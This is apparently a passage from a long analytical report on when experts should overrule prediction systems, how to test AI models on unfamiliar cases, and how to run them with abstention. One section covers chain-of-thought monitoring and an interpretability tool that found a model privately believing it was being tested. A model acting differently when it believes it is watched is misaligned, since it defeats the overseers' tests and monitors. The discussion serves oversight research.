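It also matters that each judge answers before seeing the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model and a clinician took turns going first. In 58 sampled cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. So when the model answered second, it was often repeating the clinician's list rather than independently confirming it.

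## Can people tell when the system should be overruled?

Courts, hospitals and welfare agencies that use prediction systems usually let a person see the system's answer and overrule it. The broken-leg case makes this seem sure to help, because an expert who looks at the whole case will sometimes notice a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. An expert who overruled the formula only in those cases would do better than the formula there and just as well everywhere else.

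This assumes that the expert can tell real exceptions from apparent ones. Grove and Meehl thought the broken-leg example makes that look too easy, because nobody would dispute that the person is in a cast or that someone immobilised in one won't be going to the cinema. But a parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have matured may be wrong about the prisoner, and also about how much maturity reduces reoffending. Its members may also remember mainly the exceptions that turned out well, a habit for which Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

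### Experts with the formula in hand

Psychologists tested this decades ago by giving experts a formula's answer. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) describe one such test, in which judges classifying patients as psychotic or neurotic saw the Goldberg Rule's answer for each patient and could use or ignore it. Most became a little more accurate, but every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

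In the other, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A formula got 83% of new cases right. Inexperienced clinicians got 63% without the formula's answers and 68% with them. Experienced clinicians went from 58% to 75%. Even they must have departed from the formula in at least 8% of cases, and their departures were wrong more often than right.

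In both tests, the experts had little chance to find a broken leg because they worked only from test results that the formula also used. But the tests show that people given a better predictor won't necessarily defer to it.

### When does an override pay?

Imagine a formula that gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases. It is right in 80% of the 980 ordinary cases and wrong in all of the other 20, which are true exceptions. The table shows what happens if an expert spots all 20 exceptions but also reverses the formula's answer in some ordinary cases.

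| Ordinary cases reversed | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| 40 | 28 | 32 | −4 |

The expert in the bottom row catches every exception but still makes the results worse, because 32 of the 40 ordinary answers this expert reverses were right.

If the formula is right with probability a in some group of cases, reversing its answer changes the expected number of correct answers per case by

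(1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a.

This is positive only if a is below one half, so reversing a yes-or-no answer improves accuracy only where the formula is wrong more than half the time. A fact that raised the formula's chance of error from 20% to 40% would be a serious warning, but the formula's answer would still be more likely to be right than the opposite answer.

In this example, the expert can reverse up to 33 ordinary answers, or about 3% of them, before overriding does more harm than good. If the formula were right in 95% of ordinary cases, the limit would be 22, so the limit falls as systems improve. Rarer exceptions also make the task harder: if the same 20 were spread over 10,000 cases, an expert using the original formula could reverse only about one in 300 ordinary answers.

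The threshold of one half is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose missing a disease does five times as much harm as a false alarm. A doctor should then overrule a verdict of "healthy" when the chance of disease is above one in six, and a verdict of "ill" when it is below one in six.

Grove and Meehl advised teaching clinicians that the formula usually does better than they do, and that they should overrule it only in clear-cut exceptions.

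### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A scoring tool rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

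Overrides like these are hard to score, since a judge may release more people than the tool recommends simply because he or she accepts more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

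Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew whether they would have committed misconduct if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. By comparing judges, the researchers estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

With the release rate fixed, each extra person a judge releases takes the place of someone the algorithm would have released. Overrides therefore reduce misconduct only if the people the judge detains are riskier than the people released in their place. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing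 their overrides at random.

The successful judges overruled the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Both groups of judges had similar years of experience and political affiliations, though far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used facts the tool left out. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

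A court can't easily act on this by letting only the best judges overrule the tool, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

The judges also had little chance to discover facts about the defendant that the tool lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did include some facts the tool didn't use, such as details of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns. The study is therefore strong evidence about overrides based on a file, but weaker evidence about overrides by experts who can examine or question the person.

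Research in other fields has had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study in which managers who often overruled a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### Call workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of whether people notice when a system is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool flagged the case, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

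The county later discovered that some of the tool's database searches had wrongly returned zeros. Most of the resulting score errors were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

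The workers were more likely to overrule the tool when its score was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but 57% of those that the corrected score would not have flagged. They did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk had been understated and 15% of the others.

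A later version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found a slight tendency to go along with the tool when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This is automation bias, or following a system's advice despite available information that it is wrong. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is disregarding a system that usually gives good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

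The call workers had advantages the bail judges lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct version of the records the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

The two studies also measured different things. The bail study estimated whether overrides improved the results overall, while the hotline study tested whether workers overruled the tool more often when it was wrong. Workers must do this for overrides to help, but it isn't enough. The expert in the bottom row of the table reversed every exception and only 4% of ordinary answers, and still did harm. The hotline study therefore shows that people with independent information can often detect a faulty score, but not that the county did better than it would have by always following the tool.

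People may also catch errors more readily in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an analysis of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had led to wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount the recommendations that were too harsh, but followed those that were too lenient for violent crimes.

### Testing for knowledge that isn't in the data

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm can still have information that the algorithm lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve the best available algorithm, rather than which is better on average.

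*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple test for whether doctors know something relevant that isn't in the recorded data. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical and swaps the doctors' decisions about them. If the doctors used only that data, a swap should be as likely to help as to hurt. If swaps usually make the decisions worse, the doctors must have known something else that mattered.

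Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had to either admit to hospital or send home. A standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood measurements. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor returned within 30 days.

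The score did at least as well as the doctors. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right for 60% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. It caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. The swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both had the same outcome.

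The imbalance is far too large to be chance, so the doctors were using something beyond the nine facts. It could have been whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but aren't part of the score. No algorithm restricted to those nine facts could have matched the doctors' knowledge, though one with the full medical record might have.

The test detects knowledge, but it doesn't show that overrides would help. A later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), illustrates the difference. It compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the algorithms and the three radiologists did about equally well. But in the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the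 three radiologists could partly tell which reports were wrong.

The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 images showed a collapse and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, so letting this radiologist overrule the algorithms would have produced one more correct answer overall. Another radiologist would also have added one correct answer, and the third would have reduced the total by nine.

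The radiologists' opinions were still useful as evidence. The chance of a collapse was 79% when the radiologist who cleared 35 images agreed with the algorithms, and 49% when this radiologist disagreed. A hospital could use such a disagreement to decide who needs another scan, which would be more useful than letting either side make the final decision.

### When is intuition trustworthy?

Experts often feel that the system is wrong but can't point to a specific fact that justifies overriding it. Such a feeling deserves trust only under two conditions, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of people such as fire commanders. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those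 cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

Chess meets both conditions. Bail decisions probably fail the feedback condition, for the same reason as parole decisions. This may be one reason experience didn't separate the good judges from the rest. Emergency doctors get better feedback, though they may never hear about a patient who goes home and then falls ill again.

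These conditions are hard to meet in unfamiliar cases, because nobody can have had long practice and feedback on a kind of case that has never occurred. An expert might still have learned to notice that something is odd, which would justify a closer look but wouldn't supply the right answer. General knowledge of what casts do is enough to predict that a person in a cast won't go to the cinema, even without experience of cinema-goers with broken legs. The best grounds for an override in a new situation are probably also a fact that others can check and a well-understood reason why it matters.

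### Overseeing language models, and losing the skill

Language models can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which makes them harder to oversee. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

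All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so general training didn't prevent the problem. But the higher-scoring doctors had correct advice on every case, and no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The doctors also had no separate source of information like the call workers' records.

People may also become less able to overrule a system as they use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths in the bowel during examinations. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the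 system arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without AI after the change may have had fewer growths. Other conditions at the centres could also have changed. If the doctors did lose skill that quickly, a hospital can't assume that staff who could catch a system's errors when it arrived will still be able to a year later. New staff might never acquire the skill.

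Recording their own answer before they see the system's should give people practice and keep them from simply agreeing with it. The success of Berger and colleagues' tie-break procedure, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, supports this indirectly.

### Were any of the cases really new?

Hardly any of this evidence comes from new kinds of cases. The Goldberg Rule's judges and Leli and Filskov's clinicians worked on ordinary patients. In its strict form, the swapping test can't cover unusual patients, because each patient needs a match in the records. The X-ray study's method assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, as Alur, Raghavan and Shah acknowledge.

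The hotline study comes closest to testing unfamiliar cases, because the software fault gave the tool inputs unlike those it had learned from. But the workers were handling the same sorts of families as before and had correct records to consult. The result is hopeful for cases that are new to a system and familiar to the people overseeing it, but it provides little evidence about cases that are new to both.

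The bail data must have included some rare cases, but too few to score separately. If one case in 500 were a true exception, there would have been about 76 in the study, or roughly one per judge. The developers had also built the tool on defendants from the same city and updated it several times, so the study covered familiar kinds of cases. Its data end on 16 March 2020, around the time the city suspended the tool because of the pandemic. Judges then had no recommendations to overrule, so the following months can't show how well they overrule an algorithm when conditions suddenly change.

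## How should a system be tested when its process differs from the expert's?

People often miss a system's errors, so testers need to find as many as they can before anyone relies on it. Language models are usually tested with exams written for people. We let a doctor who passes a licensing exam treat patients whose problems weren't on it because people who do well on a good exam usually know the subject. When we judge an AI system by the same exam, we assume that a system that passes will fail elsewhere only in the ways that people do.

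### The assumption behind a human exam

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat understanding a concept as having a rule that labels every example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so they use only a few different rules. An examiner therefore needs only a *keystone set*, the smallest set of questions that no person can answer all correctly without having the correct rule.

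For example, suppose an exam tests whether people know that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose also that people make only two mistakes. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines will do. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would expose both mistakes, because both groups would say yes. But a model might have learned that a haiku is any three lines with 17 syllables in total. It would pass the exam by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, yet it would wrongly accept a 6-6-5 poem.

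Mancoridis and colleagues call this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model's understanding if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. They accept that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of similar questions right, but they doubt that the score predicts how well it will do on other tasks.

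"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models for potemkins, cases where a model can define a concept but fails to use it correctly. The models had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

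Models that had defined a concept correctly had a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for recognising examples of it and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The first figure is twice the actual error rate, because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling and halves all three figures, to 28%, 20% and 20%. However, the paper describes doubling only the first, and the standard errors of the other two fit undoubled rates. The models therefore seem to have failed about 28% of the recognition questions and 40% of the other tasks.

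The reply's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and nobody tested people on these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people fail at the tasks. The reply still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

The models in that study are now old. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, with standard errors of about 0.15. A low score could mean the model wrote a faulty question or answered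 a sound one wrongly.

A more self-consistent model isn't necessarily a better one. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of a set of errors that physicians had confirmed. The study covered only ten models, so it is weak evidence that consistency makes models worse, but it does show that a model's agreement with its own work can't replace an outside check.

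Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop using human tests on AI altogether. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number but can't measure a pulse. Their standard is *measurement invariance*. If X is the set of answers and ξ the ability being measured, then for every group g,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, two test-takers of equal ability should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without evidence of this for people and models, the same score can't be assumed to mean the same ability.

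This is a good reason not to conclude from an exam score that a model has a doctor's understanding. A hospital has the narrower question of how the system will do on its own patients, and it can test that directly.

### Naming the changes to expect

Meehl's conditions for a fair comparison included testing on fresh cases that represent the setting where people will use the rule. When conditions may change, testers also need to say which settings the cases should represent. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* lists five ways new data can differ from old: in time period, place, method of measurement, severity of patients' disease, and length of follow-up.

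A hospital can list the specific changes it expects by asking its staff. The radiology department may know that it will replace a scanner next year, and managers may know that a nearby clinic is about to close and send its patients over. Each change needs its own test, because a good result at a second hospital with the same scanners is little evidence of how the system will perform with a new one.

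Some systems need tests suited to how they produce their answers. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) discusses models that learn from health records and simulate a patient's future. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the model reports a 60% risk. If an event's true risk is one in 1,000, even a perfect simulator would produce no such event in 100 futures about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), and so would report a risk of zero. Stanford HAI therefore recommends reporting results separately for rare and common events. It also recommends checking for shortcuts such as discharge codes.

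### Testing by site, period, device and subgroup

*External validation* means testing a finished model on cases from a place, time or population not used to build it. Most published clinical models have never had such a test:

- *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found external tests in 21 of 169 studies (12%). None had separately tested a model on a later period.
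- *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of AI for type 2 diabetes, found them in 11 of 47 studies (23%).
- *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found them in a third of studies.

Models usually do worse in these tests. Reviews mostly measure this by the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For models of acute kidney injury, the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of externally tested deep-learning models in which almost a quarter of studies reported a fall of more than 0.10.

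*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reports a median AUC of 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. The internal median covers 40 models and the external median only 10, so the gap doesn't measure how much a typical model's AUC dropped in external tests.

Newer models don't necessarily generalize better. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 in internal tests but drifted down in external ones.

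A test at another site isn't always fully independent. Five of the knee studies held back one centre's data from a large research project and tested on it. The project's centres shared protocols and quality control, so a model could have relied on something specific to the project and still passed. DeGrave and colleagues' warning about COVID-19 detectors also applies here, because a shortcut may work at the second hospital too.

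Testers should therefore record the site, date, device and patient group for every case, and break down the results by each. At the imaginary hospital with two scanners, the breakdown by device would expose the shortcut, because the model gives the same answer for every patient scanned on a given machine.

### Setting the shortcut against the real sign

Once testers suspect a shortcut, they can collect cases in which the shortcut and the real sign point to different answers. In the hospital example, these are patients with a shadow on the lungs whose scans came from the fixed machine, and patients without a shadow whose scans came from the portable one.

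At that hospital, such cases make up about a quarter of the total, so 100 ordinary cases would include about 25. Testers can check which cue the model's answers follow in those cases without knowing which patients were ill. If the answers match the scanner in all 25, the model relies on the scanner or on something closely tied to it. Accuracy on these cases wouldn't show which cue the model uses, because following either one gives the right answer half the time.

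In real data, the shortcut and the real sign may almost always agree, so testers have to create cases where they disagree. They could compare scans of the same patient from both machines, or move a hospital's marker from one X-ray to another. The altered image should look natural, because a clumsy edit could itself confuse the model. A harmless edit of the same size, such as moving a marker between two X-rays from the same hospital, is a useful check. If it changes the answers just as often, the problem is probably the editing.

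This method tests only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. One way to find possible shortcuts is to train a second program to guess the hospital or scanner from the image alone. If it succeeds, as the networks of Zech and colleagues did, a model could use that information, but this doesn't show that the model being tested does.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes no mistakes on n cases of some unfamiliar kind. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

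(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a perfect score on 60 cases rules out a failure rate above 5%, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 20 cases leaves open a failure rate of up to about 14%.

If that kind of case makes up 0.5% of patients, a random sample would need about 12,000 patients to include 60 such cases. The table gives approximate numbers for other failure rates.

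| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Random sample needed to find the cases for a perfect score, if they are 0.5% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 60,000 |

Testers should therefore search for rare kinds of cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. A hospital could search its archive for cases with unusual diagnoses or ask other hospitals for theirs. It can then measure the system's accuracy on each kind of case and estimate overall accuracy by weighting each result by how common that kind is.

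Sixty cases is a minimum. A system with a true failure rate of 3%, below the 5% limit, would get all 60 right only 16% of the time. Testers who want a system like this to pass need a larger sample and a rule that allows some failures.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of their kind. Sixty scans from one machine in one week may all share a feature that makes them easy, and would then provide much less evidence than 60 scans from 20 hospitals. Testing a system on more broken-leg cases also doesn't show how it handles a different kind of case, such as jury duty.

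### Giving experts the same cases

If a system's accuracy drops on unfamiliar cases, it may have relied on a shortcut, or the cases may be harder. Comparing its scores with those of experts who judge the same cases with the same information helps to separate the two explanations. The potemkin study did not include this comparison.

These comparisons need many more cases than a search for outright failure. Score each case +1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap in accuracy between them. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of cases, the standard error of the average is about √(d/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g at the usual 5% significance level, g must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

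n = 7.84 × d / g².

The Danish AI system and the radiologists disagreed on 23% of cancers. To detect a gap of five percentage points between the shares of cancers each catches, a study would need 7.84 × 0.23 / 0.05², or about 720 cancers. At about eight cancers per thousand exams, that means about 90,000 exams. For a ten-point gap, 180 cancers would be enough.

The number of experts matters too, because a few unusually good or bad ones can decide the result when the group is small. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, reviewed 56 studies of cancer models that had undergone both an external test and some test of clinical usefulness. The usefulness tests involved 499 clinicians, an average of about nine per study.

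### Reporting the worst group

An overall average depends on how many cases of each kind are in the test. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average therefore gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law matters that much more.

Reporting the worst group's accuracy alongside the average reveals failures in a small group that high accuracy in a large, easy group would otherwise hide. But with many small groups, one will look bad by chance. If a system's true accuracy is 85% in each of 20 groups of 50 patients, the lowest measured score will typically be about 75%. Testers should choose the groups before seeing the results, report the number of cases in each, and check the worst group again on new cases.

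### When one model seems to beat another

Hospitals and developers also use tests to choose between models, and small differences are easy to misread. Because of underspecification, training the same model twice can produce two versions with somewhat different accuracy. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this variation to an existing method for estimating how often claims that one model beats another are false. For tasks such as outlining a tumour, the squared standard error of the difference becomes

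SE² = (SE from the test cases)² + δ₁² + δ₂²,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between training runs of the two models. A larger test shrinks the first term but not the other two.

Based on earlier studies, Sanchez and colleagues set both δ's to one percentage point. Variation between training runs alone then gives a standard error of √2 points, or about 1.4. Even with unlimited test cases, a one-point lead for one model would leave about a 24% chance that the other method was as good or better. In their simulations, a lead had to exceed about three points before the chance of a false claim fell below 5%. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in classification accuracy wasn't enough.

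The one-point figure comes from datasets of a few hundred cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in larger datasets, but they expect it to remain substantial within subgroups, where D'Amour and colleagues found it.

This extra uncertainty applies to claims that one *method* is better than another. A hospital that tests the exact network it will use doesn't need to allow for it. But if the developer retrains the network, even changing only the random seed, the hospital can't assume the result still holds. It should repeat the tests on unfamiliar cases.

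### What can evidence about process add?

Researchers can examine a system's process directly in several ways, but some are much less reliable than they look. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's output. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced similar-looking maps. Yet in the review of knee models, 85% of studies included some form of interpretability, while only 27% included an external test.

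Testers can also read the reasoning that some language models write out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking it for signs of intended misbehaviour, though they warn that this misses some cases and may become less useful. The reasoning could also reveal a shortcut. If a model writes that a patient is probably ill because the scan came from a portable machine, testers know what to check next. They learn less if it mentions only the lungs, because a model's account of its own process can be wrong, as it was when the model described earlier said it had added by the school method.

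Written reasoning may already be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tracing a model's internal activity doesn't depend on the model's own account, but a complete trace is very hard to get. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to fully explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. In December 2026 the team announced a shift towards safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect internal activity. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors.

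One such tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. It doesn't directly reward accuracy, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

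They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, moving from testing to real use is itself a distribution shift, and a larger test of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Should only outcomes count?

Some people think that testers should ignore process and look only at results. On this view, if a system is right more often than the expert on the cases that matter, its method doesn't matter in practice. Meehl's insistence on keeping score supports this view. Medicine already works this way to some extent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. We also license doctors without examining how their brains work, and experts such as Hoffman's Psychologist D can be wrong about their own reasoning.

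*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that when language models imitate the steps people take to think through a problem, they are doing a form of reasoning, because the imitation can produce new information. It adds that much human thinking is also fast and based on experience, and that it is odd to demand flawless answers from models on problems most people would get wrong.

Even some researchers who study the insides of models have moved towards judging their work by results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically.

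The outcome view is right that a system's results should decide whether it is good enough. Bad results on the new scanner should count against a system even if the account of its process is plausible, and a strange process shouldn't disqualify a system that has done well on every kind of case it will be used on.

But nobody can test every kind of case, so testers have to choose which ones to try. At the imaginary hospital, the model scored as well as the expert, so someone who looked only at results would have no particular reason to test the model at a hospital that assigns its scanners at random. Even uncertain evidence that the model responds to the scanner would be a reason to run that test, which would then settle whether it does.

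## How should such a system be run as conditions change?

Tests before release show where a system works. Its operators must then keep it within those limits and notice when conditions inside them change.

### Setting limits on use

A hospital can start by writing down what its tests covered, including the sites, the machines, the kinds of patient and the question the system answers, which is easy to overlook. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) discusses a 1997 model that predicted whether pneumonia patients would survive with ordinary hospital care. Its developers wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care, so sending them home because the model rated them low-risk would have been dangerous.

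Software can enforce some limits, for example by rejecting scans from an untested machine. *dashi* (2026), which presents a tool for studying shifts, recommends monitoring each source of data separately and restricting use where a model doesn't transfer well enough.

Someone else has to handle cases outside the system's limits. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. In a patient's first hour, the current version's scores are unreliable unless a blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that at four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients already met the definition of sepsis before the model had a usable score. Until it has one, staff have to look for sepsis themselves, and they need to know that the lack of an alert doesn't mean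 a patient is free of it.

### Passing uncertain cases to an expert

Nobody can list every unusual case in advance, so a system also needs a way to decline individual cases, which is called *abstention*. Usually, the system estimates the probability that its answer is right and passes the case to an expert if that probability is below a confidence threshold.

Suppose a model's results on 1,000 cases look like this:

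| Model's confidence | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 665 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 |

If the model answers every case, it gets 88.5% right. If it hands the 100 least certain cases to the expert, it gets 91.7% of the rest right. If it also hands over the 200 in the middle row, it gets 95% of the rest right, but the expert then has 300 cases to answer. The model would have got 220 of those 300 right, so handing them over improves the overall result only if the expert gets more than 220 right. The expert's usual accuracy is a poor guide to this, because many cases that are hard for AI systems tend to be hard for people too.

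The method also depends on the confidence figures being *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the data shift.

A model can become more confident on unfamiliar inputs. Many models calculate a score s and convert it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose s is the number of units by which a blood marker exceeds its normal level. A patient two units above normal gets a probability of 88%. If a new laboratory machine wrongly reports the excess as four units, the probability rises to 98%. The formula gives a higher probability for any larger score, including one caused by a faulty measurement.

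The imaginary model that relied on the scanner learned at hospital A to report 85% confidence, and it would still report 85% at hospital B, where it is right only half the time. A rule that passes on cases below 80% confidence would therefore pass on none of them. Comparing each new case with the training data wouldn't help either, because none of hospital B's cases is of a new kind.

Language models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it guessed instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

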